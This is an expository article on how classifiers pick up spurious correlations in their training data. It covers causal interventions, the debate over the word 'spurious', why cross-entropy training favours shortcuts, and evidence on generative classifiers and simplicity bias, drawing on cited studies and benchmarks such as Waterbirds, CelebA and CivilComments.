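# Correlations in Training Data and the Causes of a Classifier's Predictions

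## Classifiers, correlations and causes: the background

A classifier is a model that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most classifiers learn to do this from examples that people have labelled, and they can use any property of the input that correlates with the label in those examples. Many properties correlate with a classifier's output but only some influence it, so anyone explaining the output has to work out which ones do. Researchers in medicine and economics face the same problem.

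Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) illustrate the problem with cars and bicycles in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*. Suppose a classifier learns to recognise bicycles from photographs in which the presence of a car has a correlation of 0.8 with the presence of a bicycle. Suppose also that the photographs are varied enough, and the model powerful enough, for it to recognise bicycles without relying on the cars. Photographs with cars will still get higher "bicycle" scores on average, because more of them contain bicycles. But editing the cars out of the bicycle photographs will hardly change their scores, because the cars are correlated with the predictions but don't cause them.

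That example is hypothetical, and real classifiers do not always do so well when objects are edited out of their images. Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, made such edits to images from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with 80 labelled kinds of object. Their software removed one object at a time and filled the gap with plausible background. The classifier for computer mice had an average precision of 0.88 out of 1, a good result by the standards of the time. Yet in more than 90% of cases it gave a picture with the mouse removed a higher score than some version of the same picture that kept the mouse but had another object removed. In one photograph the "keyboard" score was 4.67 with the keyboard removed and 1.99 with the keyboard present but the monitors removed. Monitors often appear with keyboards in the data, as cars do with bicycles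 in the thought experiment, but only the edits showed that the monitors were driving the score in this photograph.

### Training and testing

These classifiers are discriminative models. They estimate p(y|x), the probability of each label y given the input x, without modelling how the inputs themselves arise. Training needs a loss function, ℓ(f(x), y), which measures how far the model's output f(x) is from the recorded label y. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, step by step, to make the average loss on the training examples small. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, write the quantity that training tries to minimise as the risk,

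R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

where the average runs over the distribution that the training examples come from. Features do not appear in this expression. Two models that give the same outputs on the inputs this distribution produces have the same risk, whatever properties of the input they respond to.

Developers usually test a classifier by splitting their data at random, training on one part and measuring accuracy on the other. Because the split is random, the test examples follow the same distribution as the training examples, and statisticians call such a test set independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. This test is good at exposing a model that has merely memorised its training examples, but it cannot expose one that recognises keyboards by the monitors next to them, because monitors appear next to keyboards just as often in the test photographs.

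*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a very small example, in which a network had to tell drawings of stars from drawings of moons. In the training data, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller. A rule based on shape, the number of white pixels or position would therefore classify both the training set and the i.i.d. test set correctly. A standard fully connected network learned to use position. Its accuracy on the i.i.d. test set was high, but it fell to chance when the researchers removed the correlation between position and class.

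D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models with about the same risk. An i.i.d. test then can't distinguish a model that uses the intended feature from one that doesn't, and which one the developers get may depend on something arbitrary, such as the random seed. They distinguish this from a worse situation, in which the wrong model scores better on the test. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks may carry information from the doctor's examination that isn't visible in the photograph, in which case the model with the lowest risk has to use them, even though nobody expects ink on the skin of a patient whom no doctor has yet assessed. Testers can address both situations with a stress test, a set of inputs designed to check a particular behaviour, for instance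 by breaking a correlation that held in training.

### Interventions and causal graphs

In theories of causation, an intervention breaks a correlation by setting one of its variables from outside. Interventions are defined using a structural causal model, which lists variables and gives each an equation for its value in terms of its direct causes and, where chance plays a part, a noise term. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example. The gas level depends on the knob and on whether the gas is connected, the flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, and how well the meat cooks depends on the flame. An intervention that sets the flame to low, written do(flame = low), replaces the flame's equation with "flame = low" and leaves every other equation unchanged. The meat then comes out rare, but the knob stays where it was. Someone who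 sees a low flame can normally infer that the knob is at low, but setting the flame low by other means reveals nothing about the knob, because the intervention removes the flame's dependence on the gas level and the igniter.

For a classifier the causal graph has the same few stages whatever the task. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, draw it in this order:

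label Y → concepts Z → pixels X → prediction Ŷ

With a chest X-ray, the disease (Y) produces findings such as fluid in the lung (Z), the machine records these as pixels (X), and the model computes its output from the pixels, Ŷ = f(X). Concepts may also influence one another. Goyal and colleagues use a similar graph that starts with the concepts, where cars, bicycles, lighting and camera angle together produce the image. The arrows into the image represent real-world processes too complicated to write down in full. The arrow from the image to the output is the model, which anyone with access can run as often as they like.

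Confounding is an association between two variables that comes from a common cause. Suppose a disease produces two findings on an X-ray, and the model uses only pixels affected by the first but not the second. The second finding will still be more frequent among patients the model classifies as ill, because the disease makes both findings more frequent. Removing the second finding from the X-ray would not change the prediction, because it does not affect the pixels the model uses.

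A calculation by Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, makes the difference exact. Take a model with two inputs, each 0 or 1, that simply returns the first: f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. Let the two inputs always be equal in the data, with 0 and 1 equally likely. Among examples with x₂ = 1 the average output is 1, because x₁ is 1 in all of them. Now set x₂ to 1 by intervention and let x₁ keep its usual distribution. The average output is 1/2, exactly as it is when x₂ is set to 0. In symbols,

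E[f | X₂ = 1] = 1, but E[f | do(X₂ = 1)] = 1/2.

A model that returns x₂ instead would agree with this one on every example drawn from the data distribution, so no i.i.d. test could distinguish the two, but a single intervention does.

Pearl (2009), in *An Introduction to Causal Inference*, gives the general principle behind the calculation. A joint distribution, however well known, does not determine how things would change under new conditions, so every causal conclusion rests on some causal assumption that observation alone cannot test. This is a serious obstacle in most sciences but a mild one for a classifier's inputs, because Janzing and colleagues need to assume only that the inputs cause the output, which is true by construction. They can leave open what causes what among the real objects.

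Intervening on concepts is harder than intervening on inputs. To carry out do(car = absent), someone has to produce the picture that would have resulted without the car, and Goyal and colleagues have to assume that one concept can change while all the others stay the same. This assumption fails for concepts that exclude each other. Concepts are still worth the trouble because, as Sani and colleagues explain, a single background pixel usually makes no difference to the output, whereas a different background may change it completely. A pixel-by-pixel explanation would miss the background's effect.

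The choice of variables also decides what counts as a direct cause. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first influences the second without passing through any other variable in the graph. If the graph includes the model's raw input, such as pixels or text, no concept is a direct cause of a prediction, because concepts can affect the output only through that input. If the graph omits the pixels, "car" may have an arrow straight to Ŷ. Both graphs can correctly describe the same classifier. Concepts can also act through other concepts. For example, nightfall darkens a street scene and causes drivers to turn on their headlights. If a model responds to headlights but not to darkness, nightfall is an indirect cause of its output in a graph that includes headlights and a direct cause in a graph that omits them. So a claim that a feature directly causes a prediction is incomplete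 without the list of variables. The list matters for confounding too, because omitting a common cause, such as the lighting, leaves an unexplained association between the remaining features.

### Four relations that are easy to confuse

Much misunderstanding of what a classifier "has learned" comes from confusing four relations: a feature can correlate with the label in the data, cause the label in the world, be present in the model's internal state, or change the model's output. For example, in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated the customers of a subscription service, so that they knew every true effect, and trained a model to predict who would renew. The model predicted renewal with more confidence for customers who had reported more bugs. In the simulation, reporting a bug has no effect on renewal,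 and running into bugs makes renewal slightly less likely. Bug reports and renewal are correlated because customers who need the product more report more of the bugs they find and also renew more. The table compares this case with the cars and bicycles.

| Relation | How to establish it | Cars, for the label "bicycle" | Bug reports, for the label "renewed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feature correlates with the label in the data | Compare labels across examples | Yes | Yes |
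| The feature causes the label in the world | Change the feature in the world, or reason from causal assumptions | No | No |
| The model encodes the feature | Recover the feature from the model's internal state | Possibly | Yes, since it is an input |
| The feature changes the model's output | Change the feature in the input and run the model again | No | Yes |

The two cases have the same correlations and no effect on the label, and they differ only in the last row. A model can also encode information that its output never depends on, so finding that information in the model does not show that it affects the prediction.

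The model's reliance on bug reports is not a problem if the company only wants to forecast next year's revenue, because customers who report bugs do renew more often. It is a problem if the company uses the model to decide what to change, because it would be wrong to conclude that adding bugs would retain customers. Knowing the causes of a prediction lets an analyst work out how the model will respond to a changed input, but not what would happen if someone made that change in the world.

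A cause of the label can also affect the prediction without being one of the model's inputs. In the simulation, customers' need for the product is a strong cause of renewal. The model never receives need as an input, but need still affects its output by influencing monthly usage, discounts and bug reports, which the model does receive. *Decomposition of Global Feature Importance into Direct and Associative Components (DEDACT)* (2021) uses "variable" for the thing in the world and "feature" for the number fed to the model. A variable may influence the prediction through other variables it affects, even if the feature of the same name has no influence.

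### The dispute over "spurious"

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it comes from chance or a common cause rather than a causal link between the two variables. Machine-learning researchers use the word more loosely. For *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) read 287 papers to see why researchers called correlations spurious. The reason was that the correlation would not generalise to new data in 44% of the papers, that it was irrelevant to the task in 36%, that it was harmful in 28% and that a human would not use it in 18%. Some papers gave several of these reasons, and only 4% relied on a causal definition. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, starts from the statistical meaning but formally defines a spurious attribute as one that is not predictive of the label, which is a different condition.

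These meanings apply to different correlations. Bell and Wang point out that tides and the brightness of the night are correlated because both depend on the phase of the moon. A statistician would call this correlation spurious, but it is stable, and a model that predicted tides from moonlight might do reasonably well. Here, "spurious correlation" means a correlation that holds in the training data but is not expected to hold where the model is used. This is closest to the definition in the largest group of papers, and it applies whether or not a given model relies on the correlation.

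The dispute is more fundamental for language, because nearly every word correlates with something. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the strictest position, that every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious when the task is to understand language. With two labels, they require p(y|xᵢ) = 0.5 for each word xᵢ. "Amazing" is common in favourable film reviews, but a competent reader knows that it also appears in sarcasm and after "not", and judges the sentence as a whole. In their view, a model that relies on the word has learned a fact about how people write reviews.

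Gardner and colleagues also show how such correlations arise and why more data does not remove them. Suppose that "amazing" is equally common in positive and negative reviews, but the person collecting examples throws away a fraction r of the negative ones that contain it. For every positive example with the word, 1 − r negative ones remain, so positives make up 1/(2 − r) of the examples with the word, or two thirds when r = 0.5. Collecting more examples in the same way only makes the estimate of that share more precise and allows smaller biases to be detected statistically. Gardner and colleagues searched SNLI, a set of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and found many words that were significantly correlated with one label. Given only a single word, a model trained on SNLI put the probability of "follows" 14.7 percentage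 points higher for words strongly associated with that label than for words weakly associated with it.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this groups very different correlations together. His argument uses a toy language in which every sentence has a subject, a verb phrase and an adjective, as in "the pizza was not too greasy". The sentiment label depends on the verb phrase and the adjective, never on the subject. A number α controls how often pizza appears in positive sentences and sushi in negative ones, so that a sentence about pizza is positive with probability (1 + α)/2, or 80% when α = 0.6. "Pizza" is then correlated with the label and predicts it well, but intervening on a sentence by replacing "pizza" with "sushi" doesn't change its label.

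In the reverse case, a word affects the label without being correlated with it. Suppose half the positive sentences say that the food was delicious and half that it was not disappointing, while half the negative ones say that it was disappointing and half that it was not delicious. The words "not", "delicious" and "disappointing" are then each equally common under both labels, so none of them alone gives any information about the label. But inserting or deleting "not" reverses the label every time. A dataset can therefore fully meet the requirement of Gardner and colleagues while its labels depend entirely on the words.

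Eisenstein concludes that correlation with a single word is a poor sign of trouble. In his toy language, all the words are uninformative only when three probabilities balance exactly, and a realistic grammar would need far more such coincidences. The worrying correlations involve words that could change without changing the label. It is easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, for example, but hard to imagine reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult. The data alone is not enough to identify these words; someone has to know something about the task, such as that the actors' names do not determine whether a review is favourable. This seems right, and it is Pearl's principle applied to text. Gardner and colleagues still have a point about purpose. They grant that a system built only to sort film reviews does well to use "amazing", but they want the correlation removed from data meant to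 test whether a machine understands how language expresses sentiment.

In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) separate words that are irrelevant to the label, such as a director's name in a review, from words that are necessary for it but not sufficient, such as "not". If changing the director's name changes the prediction, the model is flawed. If removing "not" changes it, the model may be working correctly, and a tester has to check whether it relies on "not" and ignores the rest of the sentence. That is harder to test, because an example with the same "not" and a different label has to differ in some other word, which the model may also mishandle. The same difficulty arises when a model relies on word overlap, concluding that one sentence follows from another because they share most of their words. Joshi and colleagues tested RoBERTa-large on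 two sets of sentence pairs with high overlap where the second sentence does not follow from the first. It classified 93.6% of the pairs from its usual data correctly, but only 56.2% of those from HANS, a purpose-built test. The HANS pairs also use grammar that is rare in the usual data, such as the passive voice, so the low score may be due as much to unfamiliar grammar as to reliance on overlap.

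## Why training to predict labels rewards any useful correlation

For most classifiers, the loss that training minimises is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. With two classes, let the label y be +1 or −1, and let f(x) be the model's score, positive when it favours the class +1. Call the product m = y·f(x) the margin. It is positive when the model is right and grows with the model's confidence. Cross-entropy then becomes the logistic loss,

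ℓ = log(1 + e^(−m)).

This formula, like the risk in general, contains no features, so a margin of 4 gives the same loss whether it came from the shape of a bird or from the water behind it.

The shortcut often lowers the loss because the core feature does not fully determine the label. Suppose that a core feature agrees with the label in 85% of examples and a shortcut in 90%, independently of each other within each class. The model with the lowest possible loss combines the evidence from both, with a weight of log(0.85/0.15) = 1.73 on the core feature and log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 on the shortcut. When the two disagree, the model predicts the label indicated by the shortcut. The skin-cancer classifier that used doctors' ink marks is probably an example.

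In other tasks, the core feature does settle the label. Hair colour alone determines whether a person in a photograph has blond hair, so a model that ignores gender can reach the lowest possible loss. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that models trained in the ordinary way still use shortcuts such as gender. The explanation therefore has to lie in how training searches for a low loss.

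### How fitted examples lose their influence

Training changes the model by following the gradient of the loss. The slope of the logistic loss with respect to the score has size

1/(1 + e^m),

and this number acts as a weight on each example. It is 0.5 when the margin is 0, 0.12 when the margin is 2 and about 0.018 when the margin is 4. For an example that the model gets badly wrong, with a margin of −4, it is 0.98. An example therefore matters less to training the better the model already fits it, whichever feature produced the fit.

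A linear model's score is a sum of features multiplied by coefficients. Each training step changes a feature's coefficient in proportion to the average of y times the feature's value times the example's weight. At the start, all the coefficients are near zero and every example has a weight of about 0.5, so the first steps are roughly proportional to the average of y times the feature. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) show that this average is (2p − 1)B for a shortcut that takes the values +B and −B and agrees with the label with probability p.

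With B = 10 and p = 0.9, the average is 8. For a core feature that takes the values +1 and −1 and always agrees with the label, the average is 1. The model multiplies each coefficient by the feature's value again when it computes the score, so after one step the shortcut contributes 80 times as much to the score as the core feature, even though the core feature predicts the label better. A feature's contribution therefore depends on its size in the input as well as its reliability.

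Once the shortcut has raised the margins of the examples where it agrees with the label (the majority), those examples carry little weight in training any other feature. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, demonstrate this effect with two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, a small network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could just separate the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard regularisers did not restore the curved boundary. They also prove that, for very wide networks and two interacting features of unequal strength, strengthening the stronger feature reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one.

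How much does the core feature lose? Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, derive a simple answer for a network that has fully learned the shortcut and nothing else. If the shortcut agrees with the label in a share p of the examples, the loss is lowest when the margin is log(p/(1 − p)) on the majority and minus that on the remaining examples, the minority. At p = 0.9 the margins are +2.2 and −2.2, which gives majority examples a weight of 0.1 and minority examples a weight of 0.9. Each group's share times its weight is then 0.09. The two groups push the shortcut's coefficient in opposite directions, so their effects cancel and it stops growing. They push the core feature in the same direction, so their effects add up to 0.18, compared with 0.5 if there were no shortcut. In general the core feature's gradient shrinks by the factor

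4p(1 − p),

which is 0.36 at p = 0.9 and 0.04 at p = 0.99.

So the shortcut slows the learning of the core feature without stopping it. In experiments on artificial data, with fresh examples at every step, Qiu and colleagues found that a two-layer network eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even at p = 0.99. The network also kept the shortcut, because the shortcut's optimal contribution falls to zero only as the core feature's margin goes to infinity, which no finite amount of training achieves. When they limited the number of examples, the delay made final performance worse.

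### The maximum-margin argument

Limited data matters because a model can also fit the minority examples by memorising them one at a time. Whether it does this or learns the core feature depends on which requires smaller coefficients, and a theorem about linear models makes this precise. If some linear model classifies every training example correctly, the logistic loss has no minimum, because doubling that model's coefficients always lowers the loss. Training therefore never finishes, but Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the direction of the coefficients approaches that of the maximum-margin classifier. This is the model with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients) among all those that give every training example a margin of at least 1.

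In a simple case, maximizing the margin favours the core feature. Nagarajan and colleagues consider an input of two numbers, a core feature equal to the label and a shortcut equal to ±B. With coefficients w for the core feature and v for the shortcut, the margin is w + Bv on majority examples, where the shortcut agrees with the label, and w − Bv on minority examples, where it doesn't. Both margins must be at least 1, and the smallest coefficients that achieve this are w = 1 and v = 0. The maximum-margin classifier therefore ignores the shortcut, however strong the correlation, as long as the training data include at least one minority example.

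But when they tried handwritten digits, with 0–4 as one class, 5–9 as the other and an added two-valued shortcut, the maximum-margin classifier did use the shortcut. Its accuracy on test data with the correlation reversed fell steadily as the training correlation grew stronger. The result differed because the shape of a digit takes many numbers to describe, and classifying more digits by shape takes a larger norm. Classifying the whole training set using the core features alone needs a norm of N_all, and classifying only the minority needs a norm of N_min. Because the minority is small, N_min can be much smaller than N_all. When it is, classifying the majority by the shortcut and adding a little norm for the minority requires a smaller total norm than classifying everything by shape.

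For a shortcut of size 1, they prove that its coefficient v satisfies approximately

1 − 2√r ≤ v ≤ 1/r − 1, where r = N_min/N_all.

If r = 0.04, v is at least 0.6. Reversing the shortcut in a majority example then lowers its margin by 2v, or at least 1.2, which is enough to make the classifier misclassify an example whose margin was 1. If r is close to 1, the upper bound keeps v close to zero. They observe that the norm grows with the number of examples in their image datasets but do not explain why, so the argument depends on data having that property.

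They also identify a failure caused by slow convergence rather than by norms. In the two-number example, the maximum-margin classifier ignores the shortcut, but training approaches that classifier slowly. The early steps give the shortcut a coefficient, and its contribution relative to the core feature's then shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time. Halving this relative contribution requires squaring the training time, for example from a thousand steps to a million. To isolate this effect in neural networks, they built a dataset with equal numbers of majority and minority images and then duplicated the majority images until the ratio was 10 to 1. Duplicates don't change which classifier has the maximum margin, yet the networks trained with them relied more on the shortcut.

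Puli and colleagues show that the problem occurs even when the core feature is simple and the model has fewer parameters than examples. Each of their inputs has 300 numbers: a shortcut of ±10 that agrees with the label 90% of the time, a core feature of ±1 that always agrees with it, and 298 numbers of random noise. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples. It classified all of them correctly, with a loss of about a billionth, but scored below 40%, worse than the 50% expected from guessing, on test data in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

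The maximum-margin classifier relies on the shortcut because doing so keeps its norm small. To produce a margin of 1, the shortcut needs a coefficient of only 0.1, while the core feature needs a coefficient of 1. The shortcut misclassifies the minority, but the classifier can correct these errors using the noise, which differs in each example. Adding up the noise of the minority examples, each multiplied by its label, gives coefficients that raise every minority margin in proportion to d, the number of features, and change the other margins only in proportion to √d. The shortcut and noise together classify the training set correctly, but the noise learned from the training examples doesn't help classify new ones. Their theorem is that the maximum-margin classifier depends more on the shortcut than on the perfect core feature whenever the minority is small enough and B and d are large enough.

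This account suggests changing the loss. A model that uses only a perfect core feature can give every example the same margin, whereas one that uses a shortcut gives the majority larger margins than the minority. Puli and colleagues prove that, in the linear task with more examples than features, equal margins force every coefficient except the core feature's to zero. They therefore tested four losses that penalise overly large margins. One adds a multiple of f(x)² to the usual loss, a penalty that Pezeshki and colleagues had proposed to remedy gradient starvation.

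The researchers used three common benchmarks. Waterbirds has images of waterbirds and landbirds, usually against a matching background of water or land. In CelebA the task is to recognise blond hair in celebrity photographs, and very few of the blond people are men. CivilComments has online comments labelled as toxic or not, and the label is correlated with mentions of certain demographic groups. For each benchmark, a tester can divide the examples into groups by label and shortcut and report the accuracy on the worst group. When the researchers chose training settings without any information about these groups, ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 69.1% on Waterbirds, 57.5% on CelebA and 60.7% on CivilComments. Training with the four modified losses reached 74.5–78.7%, 70.3–76.7% and 65.6–67.8%, respectively.

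These are averages over only two runs each, but every modified loss beat ordinary training on every dataset, with the same data and no extra labels. This is good evidence that the usual loss contributes to the problem, though the remaining errors may have other causes and the proofs cover only linear models. Ordinary training settings also mattered. On CelebA, changing the learning rate and the weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) moved worst-group accuracy under the standard loss by more than 20 percentage points.

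### A theorem for a neural network

Neural networks are harder to analyse because they build their own features during training. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analyse the training of a two-layer network from its random starting point to its final error. Each input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive or (XOR) of the first two, so it is +1 if x₁ and x₂ differ and −1 if they are the same. Neither x₁ nor x₂ alone is correlated with the label, so a model has to combine them. The third number, x₃, equals the label except in a share λ of the examples, so a small λ means a strong spurious correlation. The remaining numbers are noise. A model that returned x₃ would be right on every example where x₃ equals the label and wrong on the rest.

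Each neuron in the network computes a weighted sum of the inputs, replaces it with zero if it is negative, and multiplies the result by an output coefficient. The network's score is the average over its neurons, and training uses the logistic loss with fresh examples at every step. The analysis divides training into three phases:

1. In a very short opening phase, each neuron's coefficient on x₃ takes the same sign as its output coefficient. From then on every neuron pushes the score towards x₃.
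2. The coefficients on x₃ grow exponentially. The part of the network that responds to XOR can grow at a similar percentage rate, but the push it gets from the data at the outset is smaller by a factor of about √d. By the end of this phase the prediction equals x₃ for almost every input.
3. For the rest of training, which is most of it, the shortcut grows more slowly and XOR hardly grows at all.

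The example weights explain the third phase. When the network predicts from x₃ alone, majority examples have a margin of about γ and minority examples about −γ. The growth rate of the shortcut is then proportional to

(1 − λ)/(1 + e^γ) − λ/(1 + e^(−γ)).

The first term is the push from the majority, which shrinks as γ grows, and the second is the opposing push from the minority. XOR gets almost no push from the majority examples because their margins are already large, and there are too few minority examples to make up for it.

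The theorem applies to a network trained for about as many steps as it would need to learn XOR without the shortcut. With probability close to 1, its accuracy is at least 1 − d^(−C) on the majority and at most d^(−C) on the minority, where C is a large constant. As the number of inputs, d, grows, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority.

The proof requires a correlation so extreme that the minority share λ is much smaller than 1/log d, which means λ shrinks to zero as the inputs get longer. LaBonte and Muthukumar need this assumption only for the third phase, since the first two also occur when λ is fixed. With a fixed λ, the majority's push eventually falls to the level of the minority's at γ = log((1 − λ)/λ), the same balance point Qiu and colleagues calculated. The shortcut stops growing there, and XOR can catch up.

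Simulations with d = 100 support this. When λ was large enough, the coefficients on x₃ grew and then shrank, and around step 500 several neurons began to respond to XOR. The network ended up with separate sets of neurons for XOR and for the shortcut, and it never entirely lost the shortcut. In further simulations at the larger values of λ, the network eventually classified both groups perfectly. For an idealised single neuron, LaBonte and Muthukumar also show that XOR overtakes the shortcut, after growing at the rate

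2λ(1 − λ)·log((1 − λ)/λ).

This is 0.40 when a tenth of the examples are in the minority, 0.09 when a hundredth are and 0.014 when a thousandth are. The paper describes the evidence for fixed λ as preliminary, and there is still no proof for the whole network. The theorem therefore shows that a strong enough shortcut can keep a network from learning the core feature in a training run that would otherwise have been long enough. It does not show that the network would never learn the feature, and the experiments suggest that it eventually would. The theorem also covers only two-layer networks trained with one core feature, one shortcut and no reuse of data. Practical training does reuse data, so a network can memorise the minority examples before it has learned the core feature.

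### Generative classifiers

If the problem is that a model can reach a low loss using only part of the input, one remedy is to train it on a task that involves all of the input. A generative classifier learns p(x|y), the distribution of inputs in each class, and chooses the class with the largest p(x|y)·p(y). With exact probabilities, this is equivalent by Bayes' rule to a perfect discriminative model, so any advantage must come from how the two approaches learn from limited data.

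Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, built such classifiers from modern generative models. For images, they trained a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures of a given class. To classify a picture, they added random noise to it, had the model estimate the noise assuming each class in turn, and chose the class with the smallest average error. For text, they trained a language model on comments that each began with a marker for their class. To classify a new comment, they ran the model on it once with each marker and chose the class whose marker made the whole comment most probable.

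In both cases a shortcut cannot bring the loss close to its minimum, because knowing the background does not help much in reconstructing the bird. Li and colleagues checked this on CivilComments by measuring each example's gradient during training. In the discriminative model, the gradient from majority examples quickly vanished, as expected from the logistic weights, and the gradient from minority examples started high and later decayed. In the generative model, the two groups had similar gradients, which increased slightly over time.

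They compared the approaches on the three benchmarks already described and two others. Camelyon17 has microscope images of tissue from several hospitals, and its test images come from a different hospital. FMoW has satellite images from various regions, and its test images come from a different period. In the table, "usual" accuracy is measured on data like the training data. "Shifted" accuracy is measured on the new hospital for Camelyon17, the worst region in the new period for FMoW, and the worst group for the other three benchmarks. The "best discriminative" column gives the highest shifted accuracy among ordinary training and three methods meant to reduce reliance on shortcuts.

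| Benchmark | Usual, ordinary training | Usual, generative | Shifted, ordinary training | Shifted, best discriminative | Shifted, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

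The generative classifier had the highest shifted accuracy on all five, but its advantage varied widely. On CelebA it was half a point better than a discriminative model trained on equal numbers of examples from each class. On CivilComments its accuracy on the worst group was 8 points higher than with ordinary training, but its usual accuracy was almost 11 points lower. This can happen without the model relying less on the shortcut. A model that labels more comments as toxic, whatever they mention, will do better on the toxic groups and worse on the others.

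The Waterbirds result is the most striking and needs the most care. Ordinary training scored 32.2% in Li and colleagues' experiments but about 69% in those of Puli and colleagues, whose best modified loss reached 78.7%, almost matching the generative classifier. Li and colleagues trained their discriminative models from scratch, which may account for much of the low baseline, while their diffusion model received images compressed by an encoder pretrained on other data. When they replaced the encoder with a simple compression fitted to each benchmark, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 79.4% to 61.7%, although shifted accuracy on Camelyon17 rose from 90.8% to 93.8%. On Waterbirds and FMoW, the generative models also followed the same relationship between usual and shifted accuracy as the discriminative ones, so their advantage on the shifted data was about what one would expect from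 models that were better overall.

The image experiments compared a diffusion network with 395 million parameters to convolutional networks, the smallest of which had 26 million. Li and colleagues found that larger convolutional networks did no better on Waterbirds, so size is an unlikely explanation. But because the networks also differed in architecture, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the generative objective.

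They did separate the effect of the objective from that of the architecture on CivilComments, by training the same language-model architecture both discriminatively and generatively. The discriminative version had a usual accuracy of 91.4% and a worst-group accuracy of 35.7%, against 79.8% and 61.4% for the generative version. Training the discriminative version to predict the text as well as the label made no difference, so the improvement in worst-group accuracy came from predicting the text given the label. This is the paper's best evidence that the objective itself has an effect. But the discriminative model in the main comparison, which had a different architecture, had a worst-group accuracy of 53.3%. Changing the architecture alone had therefore moved the result by almost 18 points, more than twice the generative classifier's advantage in the table. Kasa, Raavi and colleagues, in *Generative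 vs Discriminative?*, object more generally that evidence for generative classifiers often confuses the effects of the objective and the architecture, and comes mostly from data other than text. The matched test answers this objection for one text dataset, but the image results are still open to it.

There is also a theoretical reason not to expect generative classifiers to do better in every setting. Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, recall the classical finding that, in simple linear settings, generative classifiers need fewer examples than discriminative ones but have a higher error once data is plentiful. Li and colleagues compared two linear methods on artificial data with a core feature, a shortcut that agreed with the label 90% of the time and more than a thousand noise features. Linear discriminant analysis, the generative method, put almost no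 weight on the shortcut after as few as 16 examples, while logistic regression, the discriminative method, put substantial weight on it until it had thousands of examples.

Discriminant analysis does this by dividing the difference between the class averages of each feature by the feature's variance within a class (if the features are independent within each class). The core feature averaged +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.15. With plentiful data, its typical contribution to the score is proportional to 1/0.15², or 44, and the shortcut's is 0.8/0.36, or 2.2, whatever the shortcut's size in the input. With a standard deviation of 0.6, the core feature's contribution falls to 2.8, only slightly more than the shortcut's. In that case, Li and colleagues found that the generative method did worse than logistic regression on both the usual and the shifted data.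 A generative classifier is therefore most useful when the core feature varies little within each class, and even then it takes a lot of computation to run. The diffusion version needs about a hundred passes through the network for every class it considers, which Li and colleagues call impractically many.

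## Why a model uses some correlations and ignores others

Most inputs contain several features that correlate with the label, and a trained model usually relies on only some of them. A feature's predictivity is how often it indicates the right label, and models often rely on a less predictive feature when a more predictive one is present. As the previous section explained, one reason is that a model starts learning a feature sooner when its values in the input are large. Size is one of several properties that make a feature easy for a model to extract, and researchers now call this ease the feature's availability.

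### Early findings on simplicity bias

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained image networks on pictures that each had one of ten shapes, one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They first fitted a linear classifier to the internal activations of an untrained network with random weights, to test how well it could recover each feature. It recovered colour best, then shape, then texture. They then trained networks on pictures in which two of these features each determined the label perfectly. The trained networks encoded colour more clearly than shape, and shape more clearly than texture, the same order as before training. In some layers, shape was even harder to recover than in the untrained network, although it predicted the label perfectly.

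Recovering a feature from a network's activations shows only that the network encodes it, so Hermann and Lampinen also tested which features a network relies on. Their inputs had 32 binary digits. Half carried an easy feature, which a linear function could extract, and half carried a hard feature, which required an XOR. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time. The network still relied more on the easy feature when that feature matched the label only 80% of the time. An ideal classifier would rely more on the hard feature and, if the features are independent within each class, follow it whenever the two disagree. The network's 256 training examples were enough for it to rely on the hard feature when the easy one carried little information.

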